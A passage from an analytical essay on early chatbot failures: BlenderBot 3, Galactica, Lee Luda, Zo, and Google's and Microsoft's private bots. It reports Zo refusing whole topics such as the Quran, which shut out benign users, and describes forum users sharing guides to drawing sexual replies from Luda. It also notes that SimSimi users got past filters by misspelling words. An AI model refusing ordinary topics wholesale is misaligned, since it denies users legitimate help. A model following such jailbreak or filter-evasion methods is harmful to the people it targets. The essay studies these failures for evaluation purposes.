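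Xu and colleagues also divided the conversations into standard and adversarial ones. They called a conversation adversarial if the bot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. The table gives their results.

| | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 227,637 | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Bot messages | 2,762,243 | 1,962,639 | 799,604 |
| Bot messages users flagged as inappropriate | 0.101% | 0.099% | 0.104% |
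| Bot messages annotators judged inappropriate | 1.1% | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Users' messages annotators judged inappropriate | 10.3% | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot messages annotators judged bad for any reason | 16.9% | 14.5% | 22.8% |

Annotators judged users' messages inappropriate about nine times as often as BlenderBot 3's. Most users were polite, but even in standard conversations their rate was eight times the bot's. This comparison makes the model look slightly better than it was, because the classifier and keyword list had already replaced some of its worst replies with harmless remarks, which also counted as bot messages. The bot's 1.1% rate is therefore for the whole system, and the model's own rate was probably higher.

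The adversarial label is rough, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. In a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, one flagged message was enough to exceed the 5% threshold. The classifier also checked both sides, so the bot's own rejected replies may have helped make some conversations count as adversarial. Lowering the threshold to 1% raises the share of conversations labeled adversarial from 26% to 47%. At that threshold, annotators judged 1.8% of bot messages inappropriate in the adversarial group and 0.3% in the standard group. The rates depend on the threshold, but the bot did worse in the adversarial group at both.

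Applying the annotator rates to all the bot's messages gives about 19,000 inappropriate messages in adversarial conversations and 12,000 in standard ones, which the classifier had rated mostly harmless. Most of the inappropriate messages therefore came in conversations with hostile users, but more than a third came in standard conversations.

Annotators judged that 6.4% of BlenderBot 3's messages ignored what the user had just written and 6.0% were nonsensical. An average conversation contained about two bad replies, which were usually of these kinds and much less often offensive.

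The logs are of little use for judging truthfulness because the annotators had no separate category for false statements. A fluent claim that Trump was still president could have been marked as a good reply. The logs also exclude users who opted out of data sharing through a box on the screen, and those who had something to hide may have opted out more often.

### Why users reported so little

The annotator rate is about eleven times the user flag rate, mostly because users rarely used the buttons. Only 31% of users gave any feedback, and 81% of conversations contain no reaction. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than one bot message in twenty, whereas annotators had to judge every message they were shown.

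Behrooz and colleagues watched 40 participants use the chatbot and found that people held back feedback because reacting to a message meant interrupting the conversation to do a different task. One participant said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it." Participants rated their willingness to help AI research in this way at 4 out of 5 on average, but people who had just agreed that feedback was worthwhile still found it a distraction.

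Users and annotators also disagreed about what was inappropriate. When Xu and colleagues had annotators judge the 2,272 bot messages that users had flagged as inappropriate, they called 45.8% of them good. Some users may have flagged harmless messages to confuse Meta, and others may have objected to a political opinion that annotators found acceptable.

This makes it possible to estimate how much the flags missed. Annotators judged 54.2% of the flagged messages bad, or about 1,230. Even if every one of those was bad because it was inappropriate, that is only 4% of the roughly 30,000 inappropriate messages that the annotator rate implies. Users missed or ignored at least 24 out of 25. (The 2,272 messages are 0.08% of the bot's total and not 0.10%, a discrepancy that Xu and colleagues do not explain. Using the higher figure would barely change the result.)

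The annotator rate of 1.1% is also uncertain. Annotators judged about 70 of roughly 6,000 bot messages inappropriate, so sampling error could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 1.4%. Because inappropriate messages are rare, even a few mistakes by annotators can affect the rate substantially. If the majority of three annotators wrongly flagged one acceptable message in 300, those mistakes would account for almost a third of the 1.1%. Still, no plausible error of this kind would bring the annotator rate down to 0.10%.

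User flags missed a larger share of the problem in adversarial conversations than in standard ones, so we can't correct for the gap by multiplying every flag rate by eleven. The annotator rate was four times as high in adversarial conversations, but the user flag rate hardly changed. Flags therefore understated the problem about sixfold in standard conversations and 23-fold in adversarial ones. Someone who is trying to get a bot to insult a minority has no reason to report it when it does.

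User flag rates are therefore a poor way to compare chatbots. A bot with many hostile users could look as safe as one with few, and an easier reporting button could make a bot look worse. The flags are useful for finding examples to examine, which was partly why Meta collected them.

### The chance of an offensive reply

Because a conversation gives the bot several chances to fail, the share of conversations with an inappropriate reply can be higher than the annotators' rate of 1.1% per reply. If each of 12 replies independently had a 1.1% chance of being inappropriate, the chance that none were would be 0.989^12, or about 88%. Roughly 12% of conversations would contain at least one inappropriate reply.

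The real share is probably lower because failures cluster. One offensive remark makes another more likely in the same conversation, since the same user keeps goading the bot, the subject stays the same, and the model's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one. The same total number of bad replies therefore falls into fewer conversations.

The share of conversations that go wrong can depend heavily on how inappropriate replies cluster. At twelve replies per conversation and a 1.1% rate, 100 conversations contain about 13 inappropriate replies. If the conversations that went wrong contained two such replies on average, between 6 and 7 in 100 went wrong. If they contained four, only about 3 in 100 did. Meta's released logs would allow a better estimate if annotators judged whole conversations instead of separate messages.

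The risk depended heavily on the user. If failures are again assumed to be independent, about 7% of standard conversations would contain an inappropriate reply, compared with 28% of adversarial ones. Both figures would be lower if failures clustered in the same conversations. Even if only 3% of all conversations contained an inappropriate reply, that would be nearly 7,000 in 15 weeks, so journalists could report many real failures while most users saw none.

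### How publicity changed the users

Before the launch, Meta placed advertisements to bring a small number of people to the site. Xu and colleagues write that these visitors had far fewer adversarial conversations than later visitors, set off the safety classifier less often, and talked much less about divisive politics or Meta. After the launch, many conversations were about political disputes, Facebook and Zuckerberg.

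The change coincided with press and social media coverage, but the coverage may not be the only cause. People who click on an advertisement may differ from people who seek out a new Meta chatbot, regardless of any scandal. Xu and colleagues also give no figures for the advertising test, so we can't tell how large the change was. Still, it shows that the test was poor preparation for the launch because, like Microsoft's user tests of Tay, it revealed little about hostile users.

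The share of responses that users flagged as rude or inappropriate fell slightly as BlenderBot 3's users became more hostile, so the flag rate did not reveal the change. Shuster and colleagues reported a rate of 0.16% in the launch post. Since they published that figure on launch day, it must come from earlier visitors, probably those who had clicked on the advertisements. The rate was 0.11% by 8 August and 0.10% over the whole period to 17 November.

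Design can influence users too. Xu and colleagues point to LIGHT, an earlier text game in which people earned points for playing a character well, and most of them behaved well towards the bots. Behrooz and colleagues gave half of their 40 participants a version of BlenderBot 3 with a simple cartoon face. Those participants rated the bot more favourably on all but one question, although most did not think the face had affected them. The study measured opinions, not abuse, and its participants were paid and watched, so it cannot show that a face would have deterred trolls.

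BlenderBot 3's overall annotator rate of 1.1% depends partly on the share of its messages that came from adversarial conversations, which was 29%. If that share had been 10% and the bot had behaved as it did in each kind of conversation, the overall rate would have been about 0.8%. If the share had been half, the rate would have been about 1.5%. A fair comparison between BlenderBot 3 and a later chatbot therefore has to match the users or at least separate the hostile conversations from the rest.

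## Galactica, Meta's science model of November 2022

When asked, Galactica wrote encyclopedia articles, literature reviews and research papers that looked professional but contained invented claims and references. It is a useful baseline because its developers measured how often it made errors and published many of the figures in the paper released with the model.

### How Galactica worked

Taylor and colleagues, the Papers with Code team at Meta AI, thought that scientists had too much to read and that search engines only helped them find documents. They hoped that a language model could store the literature in its parameters and write reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes directly.

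Meta trained five models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on a collection that included 48 million papers as well as textbooks, encyclopedias, computer code, chemical formulas and protein sequences. For about 40 million of the papers, the team had only the abstract because the full text was not open access, so the training text included their conclusions but not the methods or data behind them. When drawing on Semantic Scholar, one of its main sources, the team also left out psychology, economics, history, philosophy and several other fields because of concerns about quality.

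The team replaced each citation in the training text with the cited paper's title and an author's surname, placed between an opening and a closing marker. To get a reference, a user could write a sentence and add the opening marker. The model then wrote a title and surname without looking anything up.

Another pair of markers enclosed worked steps. When people write out a solution, they skip the steps they do in their heads, so those steps are missing from ordinary training text. Taylor and colleagues collected or wrote roughly 21,500 problems with more of the steps spelled out. For sums too hard to do mentally, the examples included a short program that a computer could run. The team didn't run the model's programs during its tests, so the model also had to predict what they would have printed.

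These problems were among the task prompts that the team included in the original training instead of fine-tuning the model afterwards. Fine-tuning takes expertise that many users lack, and it can make a model worse at tasks unlike those it was fine-tuned on. With the prompts included, even a fairly small model might answer questions and summarise text without fine-tuning. But about three-quarters of the prompt text concerned the properties of chemicals, and only about 1% was dialogue. Taylor and colleagues list no category of prompts for declining a request or admitting ignorance, and Galactica had no later instruction tuning or RLHF to teach either.

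### What the developers measured

Taylor and colleagues tested citations in three ways, and the largest model outscored the best search tool in each test. When asked for the paper that introduced a machine-learning method or dataset, the model was right in 51.9% of 644 cases, compared with 30.9% for the search tool. For the paper that introduced a concept from another field, the scores were 69.1% and 17.3% over 110 cases. For the missing reference in a passage from a real paper, they were 36.6% and 8.2% over 1,869 cases.

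As a research finding this was impressive, but for somebody writing a paper the same numbers are poor. If a passage mentions five machine-learning methods, and each citation independently has a 51.9% chance of being right, all five will be right about 4% of the time. (The 36.6% is a little harsh, since several references may suit a passage and the test accepted only the original one.)

It also matters whether the model's wrong references were to real papers or invented ones. A reader can at least check a real paper, but an invented reference wastes their time and may end up in print. The Galactica paper's only figures on this come from an experiment with a smaller version of the model, with 6.7 billion parameters. The table shows the results for machine-learning methods, grouped by how often the training text cited the right paper.

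| Citations in the training text | Right paper | Invented paper | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% |
| 5 to 9 | 36.3% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| 25 to 49 | 53.4% | 8.7% | 37.9% |
| 100 to 499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 27.1% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

The model therefore invented references most often for obscure papers, which researchers would most want help finding. It did even worse on datasets, inventing references in 62.5% of cases where the training text cited the right paper only once.

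The team had also tried replacing titles with ID codes. For methods whose paper had a single citation, this cut invented references to 3.5%, but the model gave some other wrong answer 94.7% of the time. A title contains words related to the subject, which help the model find the right paper but also make up a convincing one. Taylor and colleagues chose titles for their accuracy and acknowledged the trade-off. They write that smaller models were more prone to inventing titles, but give no rate for the 120-billion-parameter version.

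A fairly simple check could have caught many of the papers Galactica invented. According to Galactica's website, as quoted in The News International's *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier*, the training text contained more than 50 million unique references. Software could have compared each title the model wrote with that list and flagged any without a match. It would still have missed real papers cited for claims they don't contain. Taylor and colleagues list verification under future work and call it critical for production use.

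Galactica's other knowledge scores were also good for a language model of the time but too low for a reference work. The largest version correctly wrote 68.2% of 434 popular equations, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3. It solved 20.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, compared with 8.8% for PaLM, a Google model more than four times its size. Size helped little on TruthfulQA, where the largest version scored 26% and the smallest, with about a thousandth of the parameters, scored 19%.

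Galactica scored well below the other models for toxicity, even after toxic openings. The team had the model continue 5,000 opening phrases from a standard test, 25 times each, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. On StereoSet, another test of preference for stereotyped sentences, Galactica scored 56.2 and OPT-175B scored 59.9, where 50 is ideal. In the CrowS-Pairs test described earlier, Galactica did worse than OPT-175B only in the age category.

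Without any feedback training, Galactica thus wrote less toxic text than comparable models. The obvious reason is its scientific training text, though Taylor and colleagues say they did not separate that text's effects on their benchmarks from those of the task prompts. They also advised against using the model for general knowledge about society, and wrote that it probably needed additions to offset its bias towards popular papers before production use.

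### Two days online

Papers with Code announced the demo on Tuesday 15 November, the date given in Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, promoted it the same day. In a tweet quoted in Gelman's *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work* (2022), he promised that Galactica would turn typed text into "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

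Scientists were posting mistakes and complaints by the next day. Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. In a notice that *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reprints, Papers with Code thanked people for their feedback and wrote that it had "paused the demo for now", but gave no reason.

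Some journalists reported that the demo lasted two days and others three, because it ran from Tuesday to early Thursday, which is about two days but spans three dates.

Meta withdrew the website's text box but left the model available. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* took the notice to mean that researchers would have to ask for access, whereas The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* pointed out that anyone could still use the code. The largest version remains on Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site, under a non-commercial licence. Its page, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, shows 701 downloads in a month.

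### What users got

The best-known failures came from silly requests. In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, Marcus credits David Chapman with perhaps the first, a fabricated account of bears in space. Another user asked for papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass. In *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, an article for a newspaper run by Wikipedia editors, JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues (2022) quote the claim that "crushed glass is a source of dietary silicon". They also describe a generated review of studies in which feeding glass to pigs improved their weight and reduced deaths.

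These users had asked for something false, and Galactica continued the prompt, as a base model does. JPxG and colleagues compare it to typing "The reason Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada is because", which a language model will complete with a reason. They add that if eating glass were healthy, papers about it would probably look like Galactica's.

People with ordinary requests got false answers too. JPxG and colleagues asked for an article about their own newspaper and got one with the false claim that it had started in print. Marcus found that 85% of a generated encyclopedia entry about himself was wrong, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022).

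Mathematicians had the same experience. On the morning of the withdrawal, van Doorn and Commelin (2022) shared examples on a discussion board for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In one, Galactica described the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a difficult modern proof in Lean, as a video game published by Ubisoft.

Another request was for Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem states that a^p + b^p = c^p has no solution in positive whole numbers when p is greater than 2. Galactica instead wrote that, for an odd prime p, if p divides a^p + b^p − c^p, then p must divide a, b or c. This looks like number theory, but it is false. When p = 3, a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1, the expression is 8 + 8 − 1 = 15, which is divisible by 3, although none of a, b and c is. A student looking up the theorem probably wouldn't look for a counterexample, though a mathematician can find this one in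 a minute.

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tested the demo on subjects he knew. Vice quotes him as saying that the output was wrong or biased in every case but "sounded right and authoritative". Some of the output attributed nonexistent papers to real researchers.

### Why false science is harder to catch than abuse

Anyone who read Tay's tweet praising Hitler could see the problem, but the wording of a false scientific article is usually inoffensive. Readers have to know the subject already or look up the references to notice the error, and those who know the subject need the article least.

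People are less likely to check text in a scientific format. A citation normally means that an author has read a source and found support in it, but Galactica produced citations without doing that reading. Black warned of an era of "deep scientific fakes", in which researchers would be cited for papers they never wrote and other authors would copy the false references into their own work. The errors could then reach people who had never used Galactica.

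A model's errors are more dangerous when it is often right. People would soon stop trusting a model that was always wrong, but if it names the right paper half the time, they may trust it enough to stop checking. Marcus worried about how closely such systems mix truth with invention.

Tools built to catch abuse are not much help with output like Galactica's. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* reports that, when asked about linguistic prejudice, the demo generated the claim that Black people "don't have a language of their own". This is racist and false, but it contains no slur or threat, so a detector for hostile wording could easily miss it. The demo's topic filter blocked "AIDS" but let through the request about eating glass.

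### Critics and defenders

Some critics rejected the whole idea. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in The Decoder, argued that language models have no access to truth, only to the distribution of word forms in their training text. This describes the training correctly and helps explain the invented references, but Galactica, using word patterns alone, still named the right paper more often than the search tools did.

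Dan Elton objected that Meta had set out to help researchers overwhelmed by papers but had built a model that produced more text, some of it seriously wrong. This objection applies much more to writing whole articles than to suggesting a reference, which a user can look up. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, blamed the way Meta had promoted Galactica. According to Gizmodo, he told CNET that people had heard it was a source of facts when it behaved like a fancy autocomplete game.

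On the Galactica site, Meta told users to verify what they read, gave no guarantee of truthful output, and warned that text might sound "very authentic and highly confident" and still be wrong. According to Ross Taylor, the lead author, the demo carried four disclaimers about invented content. But JPxG and colleagues found the warning note at the bottom of a long explanation of how good Galactica was.

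LeCun argued that Galactica was a convenience for writers, like a driving assistant in a car, and did not replace their own thinking. Its developers, Taylor and colleagues, used it that way when they had it suggest missing citations and help draft the abstract and conclusion of their own paper. As experts, they could reject bad suggestions. The comparison is weaker for a user who asks for a complete article on an unfamiliar subject and cannot spot its errors.

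After the demo closed, LeCun tweeted bitterly, "It’s no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He also endorsed a post blaming critics such as Marcus for the loss of a useful demo. Gelman found this baffling, since Meta had both launched the demo and decided to remove it.

Machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng took a position between the two camps in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. Ng supported the researchers, praised the technical work and asked for less vitriol, but saw a risk of large-scale fakery and would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo, perhaps through trials with limited access. Ng thought part of the anger came from distrust of Meta. Stability AI had met little criticism when it released its image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards. Ng did not think the difference in treatment was unfair,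 because a company's record matters and large companies can spread a product faster.

A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, conceded more in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model*. She said that Galactica was a research project with a low-key release, that Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect, and that the model should have come with a guide to responsible use. She also claimed that Galactica made things up less than other models did. The equation and TruthfulQA scores give this some support. But invented citations caused most of the alarm, and Taylor and colleagues compared those only between versions of Galactica, so they offer no evidence that it invented fewer than other models did.

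Taylor's account, which Willison reprints, is more self-critical. A team of eight had done work that other companies gave to about ten times as many people, and by the launch it was overstretched and had "lost situational awareness". Taylor complained that journalists had tested Galactica outside its domain, but added that the team should have known better. The complaint is fair for bears in space and Marcus's biography, but it doesn't apply to the questions about mathematics or to Black's tests.

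### What caused the withdrawal

LeCun and Pineau, both at Meta, gave different reasons for closing the demo. According to Gizmodo, LeCun said the team was "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter" that it took the demo down. Pineau said Meta wanted to make sure nobody was misled into using it. Both may be true, and on either account Meta acted because of the reaction to false output. No one has described a new technical discovery between Tuesday and Thursday, and the developers had already published the weaknesses that users found.

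Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, blame the gaps between the model, the way Meta promoted it and what people did with it in public. On the site, Meta promoted Galactica as a way to solve information overload and said it was trained on "humanity's scientific knowledge", while the paper listed missing sources, popularity bias and weak general knowledge among its limitations. They contrast Galactica's release with those of OPT-175B and BlenderBot 3 earlier in 2022, when Meta gave more detail about the models' limitations and made less ambitious claims.

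Meta's wish for training data was a reason to keep BlenderBot 3 online, but it doesn't explain why Meta closed the Galactica demo, since Taylor's team wanted such data too. Different expectations are a more likely reason. An offensive remark from a chatbot presented as an experiment is embarrassing, while a false reference defeats the purpose of a tool for finding references. However, this comparison covers only two launches by one company, and the teams and critics also differed.

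Chartier-Edwards and colleagues suggest that Meta's organisation played a part too. The company imposed a hiring freeze in May 2022 and then reorganised its AI research. Its Responsible AI team lost almost half its staff between 2021 and 2022. They do not show that the Responsible AI team would otherwise have reviewed Galactica, so the link is plausible but unproven. Taylor's description of an exhausted team is more direct evidence that nobody had time to plan the launch properly.

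The model's later history also suggests that presentation mattered. The same model has stayed available on Hugging Face without a comparable scandal, with a description that warns of invented content, especially on less-cited subjects, and cautions against production use without safeguards. But the largest version needs a powerful server, so it has far fewer users than the free online demo had, and most of them know what a language model is.

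Misuse was the least important cause. It produced the jokes that spread fastest, but Black, the Wikipedia editors and the mathematicians had all used Galactica more or less as advertised. The underlying cause was that the model often made things up. Meta's own researchers had documented this limitation, but its publicity promised more than the model could deliver. If Meta had launched Galactica more modestly, it might have kept the demo open, as it did with BlenderBot 3, but the references would have been just as unreliable.

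Instruction tuning and RLHF could have taught Galactica to refuse to write an article praising eating glass, or to say that the request is based on a mistake. The model may have lacked the knowledge to handle requests about Fermat's Last Theorem or a rarely cited paper, and in those cases such training could at most have taught it to admit uncertainty.

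## Lee Luda, Zo and the chatbots kept private

Tay, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica came from two large American companies and became famous because they went wrong, so they may not be typical of the chatbots that came before ChatGPT. A Korean startup withdrew its chatbot Lee Luda in January 2021 and released a rebuilt version 21 months later. Microsoft replaced Tay with Zo, which lasted nearly three years and refused to discuss whole subjects. Google and Microsoft also built chatbots that they kept private or released only in part.

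### Lee Luda's first three weeks

Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, launched Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The bot had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021).

Luda replied with messages that people had already written. Scatter Lab already ran two apps that analysed people's private messages, Text At and Science of Love. According to Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*, users of Science of Love paid about $4.50 to submit a chat from KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging app, and find out whether the other person liked them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab trained its models on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of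 the apps. It also filled Luda's database of replies with about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. According to Yoon's university slides, *이루다 Overview* (2023), the system first searched for candidate replies, then used a neural network to choose among them.

On 30 December someone posted on Arca.live, a male-dominated forum, about sexualising Luda, and users began sharing guides to getting sexual replies. Screenshots of Luda's remarks about minorities also spread. Buaeri reports in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* that Luda answered a question about lesbians with "creepy" and "disgusting", and said Black people looked creepy. When a user asked "What if someone is disabled?", it replied that they would inevitably have to die. Scatter Lab apologised on 11 January 2021 and announced it was suspending the service.

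Three days earlier, chief executive Kim Jong-yoon had denied that this was a repeat of Tay. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) quotes Kim as saying that Luda would not immediately learn from its conversations with users. Oh agrees that it learned only from messages collected beforehand. Luda's remarks therefore probably came from the database and the way the software picked replies.

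Oh doubts that couples' private chats were full of hatred towards gay people, though nobody outside the company can check. The chatbot could have made the remark even if they weren't. Somebody may have texted a partner that some insects looked creepy and disgusting, and software searching for a natural-sounding answer could have reused the message when a stranger asked about lesbians. This is a guess, but it fits the chatbot's design and would explain why Scatter Lab's main safeguard, a list of banned words, did not block the remark.

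Kim described how Scatter Lab made the list in an interview with 채 (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*. The company ran a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people and banned biased and violent words that came up. About 820,000 people then talked to Luda. If one user in 10,000 would draw out a particular offensive reply, the chance of anyone in the pilot seeing it would be only 18%, but about 82 members of the public would see it. A longer list would also do little about a sentence like "I don't like that person", which Kim gave as an example of words that become discriminatory only in context.

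Luda may already have had a form of feedback training. Yoon lists "SSA labeling data" among the data Scatter Lab used in 2020 to fine-tune how Luda chose replies. SSA normally stands for sensibleness and specificity average, a measure Google introduced with its chatbot Meena. People judge whether a reply makes sense and whether it is specific to the conversation. "They look disgusting" can meet both criteria, so training on these labels would not have taught the model to avoid it.

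### The privacy case

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission began investigating on 12 January, the day after Scatter Lab announced the suspension. On 28 April 2021 it found eight violations of privacy law and ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won, about $92,900. (Oh gives 133 million, but the two parts that Yonhap lists, 55.5 and 47.8 million, add up to the lower figure.)

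The decision concerned how Scatter Lab used people's data, not what Luda said. The sign-up terms for the two apps mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission ruled that nobody could have gathered from this that their messages would go into a chatbot. It also found that Scatter Lab had trained its models without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The company had posted 1,431 messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, revealing 22 first names and 34 locations. Oh adds that the person at the other end of each chat had not agreed to anything.

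Kim maintained that Scatter Lab had stripped letters and numbers from the database to protect people. Both accounts could be true, because the commission's finding was about the messages used for training, while Kim was talking about the database of replies. Still, removing digits and Latin letters would not remove a name typed in Korean.

RLHF could not have fixed this part of the scandal, because a polite Luda built from the same messages would have broken the same law. The privacy complaints also make the suspension a poor measure of how abusive the bot was. Oh points out that Scatter Lab kept Luda running during the arguments about sexual harassment and suspended it only after people also accused the company of privacy breaches.

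### What Scatter Lab changed

On 15 January 2021, Scatter Lab decided to discard Luda's entire database and conversation model, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. It relaunched the bot as Luda 2.0 on its own platform on 27 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* and Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* describe the new version.

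| | Luda, December 2020 | Luda 2.0, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Private messages, without valid consent | New data with personal details disguised and no specific age or gender |
| Source of replies | A database of about 100 million messages | Luda Gen 1, a model with 2.3 billion parameters that writes each reply |
| Fine-tuning | Labels for choosing replies | Examples of conversation that builds a close relationship |
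| Protection against abuse | Banned words | A model that detects abusive messages from users, prepared replies, and penalties for abusers |

Switching to generated replies dealt with the complaint that Luda repeated strangers' messages, though a generator can still memorise pieces of its training text. The switch did not obviously make abuse less likely. Yoon notes that developers can control a database fairly easily by filtering out bad replies, but a model that writes its own replies is harder to control and needs fine-tuning for safety. Luda 2.0's other safeguards therefore had to make up for some of the lost control.

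The abuse detector checked users' messages for sexual content, aggression and bias. If it found any, Luda avoided the subject or gave a prepared reply, such as "Isn't that a prejudice?" to an attack on a minority. The detector resembles BlenderBot 3's safety classifier, except that Luda could object to the remark instead of only changing the subject.

None of these accounts mentions RLHF. Scatter Lab used supervised fine-tuning in a step it called "Relationship Point Fine-tuning". Asia Economy explains that the company worked out what makes a good conversation and put that into the training data. Kim also told 채 in 2021 that three people checked whether each piece of data was discriminatory. Checking training data is not quite the same as judging the chatbot's replies, so whether Luda 2.0 had feedback training depends on details that Scatter Lab has not made public.

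The company did publish a safety rate. It judged 99.56% of a random sample of Luda 2.0's replies safe, against a target of 99%, so about one reply in 227 was unsafe. Some users had more than 300 "conversations" (presumably exchanges) with the bot on their first day, and 300 replies would contain 1.3 unsafe ones on average.

The new Luda's unsafe rate of 0.44% is hard to compare with the 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's messages that annotators judged inappropriate, because Lee gives neither the sample size nor the definition of a safe reply, and the two bots had different users and languages. There is also no matching figure for the Luda of 2020. The new version was probably safer, given how crude the old safeguards were, but we can't say by how much or which change was responsible.

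The improvement did not carry over to everything Scatter Lab made. A reporter who tried Zeta, its later platform for chatting with fictional characters, found "profanity and vulgar language were rampant", according to Asia Economy's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults*. By then the company had years of experience with abuse detection. How much rough language a chatbot produces depends partly on how much its developer is willing to allow.

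### Zo and the cost of blocking topics

Microsoft launched Zo on the messaging app Kik in December 2016, nine months after Tay. Zo's longest conversation in the first weeks lasted 9 hours and 53 minutes. Microsoft later added the bot to Facebook Messenger, GroupMe and other services, then closed it in stages in 2019, starting with Twitter, Skype and Kik in March and ending with GroupMe on 7 September.

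Zo avoided trouble mainly by refusing to talk about certain subjects. In a 2018 Quartz article, the journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin called it "politically correct to the worst possible extreme". She wrote that Zo would not engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, whether the user was hostile, neutral or friendly, although it would discuss Christianity.

The criticism is fair. A filter that reacts to the word "Quran" treats a Muslim talking about a family celebration the same way as someone abusing Muslims, so it mostly refuses the people it should protect. A test that checked only for offensive text would also count those refusals as safe replies. Luda 2.0 avoids this in principle by checking for a hostile attitude, but that requires a classifier to judge context, and it will make mistakes that a word list would not.

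Blocking topics did not even stop offensive remarks about them. In July 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed reporter that the Quran was "very violent". The filter may have checked only what users wrote, not what Zo wrote, so a question about healthcare would not have triggered it. Microsoft may also have added the block on religion after the incident. The remark caused a few days of bad press, and Microsoft kept Zo online.

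### Meena, LaMDA and DialoGPT

In January 2020, Google announced Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on public social media conversations. Google said it would not offer a public demo because of safety and bias challenges, though it was considering whether to share the model with researchers. The company had used a classifier to remove sensitive or toxic replies from the sample conversations in its Meena paper, but it evidently did not think this was enough for a public launch.

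Its successor, LaMDA, which Google presented in May 2021, was trained on human feedback. Crowdworkers labelled replies for safety and quality, and Google fine-tuned the model to predict those labels. LaMDA then generated several candidate replies, dropped any with a low predicted safety score and ranked the rest by quality. This method used people's judgements without reinforcement learning. Almost nobody outside Google could try the chatbot.

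In August 2022, the month BlenderBot 3 launched, Google started letting small groups of people in the United States use LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. The app offered three narrow demos, one of which kept the conversation on dogs. Even after feedback training, Google was not convinced that an open launch was safe, and it warned that the model could still produce harmful replies and stereotypes.

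Microsoft released only part of DialoGPT in 2019. It trained the model on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, after leaving out some forums and filtering for offensive phrases. It published the model's parameters but not the decoder, the code that turns the model's probabilities into replies. According to the paper on DialoGPT, the model could still cause offence and might agree with unethical or biased statements, and anyone who wanted to generate text had to supply their own decoder. A competent programmer could write one quickly, so the restriction mainly kept out casual users.

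### Which failures became famous

Google kept Meena and LaMDA private, so they could not fail in public as Tay did. If released to the same public, they might have done as badly as BlenderBot 3, or much better. The list of early scandals therefore reflects which companies were willing to risk a public release as well as how their models behaved.

The list is narrower still because people publicise only some chatbot conversations. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, note that people who test chatbots sometimes post the replies to share or show off, and a dull, polite reply is hardly worth posting. Offensive conversations were also common enough outside the famous cases for researchers to study them in bulk. In *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, Song, Hong and colleagues analysed patterns of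 offensive language in 6,254,261 exchanges from SimSimi, a commercial chatbot rarely mentioned in accounts of Tay and ChatGPT. They found that users got past filters by misspelling words.

Comparing a new chatbot only with those that caused scandals can make chatbots seem to have improved when they haven't. Suppose ten chatbots are equally abusive and each has a one-in-five chance of causing a scandal. On average, two of them become famous. An eleventh that is just as abusive has an 80% chance of avoiding a scandal. If it does, people who compare it with the famous ones will probably conclude that the technology has improved.

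Filters are another reason not to use Tay as the baseline for judging RLHF. Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, also had no RLHF, but it lasted about 1,500 times as long. Nobody published Zo's rate of offensive replies, and Microsoft may have changed more than the filters, but blocking topics is the most obvious reason it caused so much less trouble. Comparing ChatGPT with Tay therefore credits RLHF with any improvement that filters alone would have achieved. BlenderBot 3 is a fairer baseline because it had a classifier and a keyword list, and Zo would be too if Microsoft had released its logs.

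## Experiments that compare a model with and without feedback training

The clearest way to measure the effect of feedback training is to give the training to only one of two copies of a base model and test both on the same prompts. Meta did roughly this with BlenderBot 3.

### BlenderBot 3x and the Cringe loss

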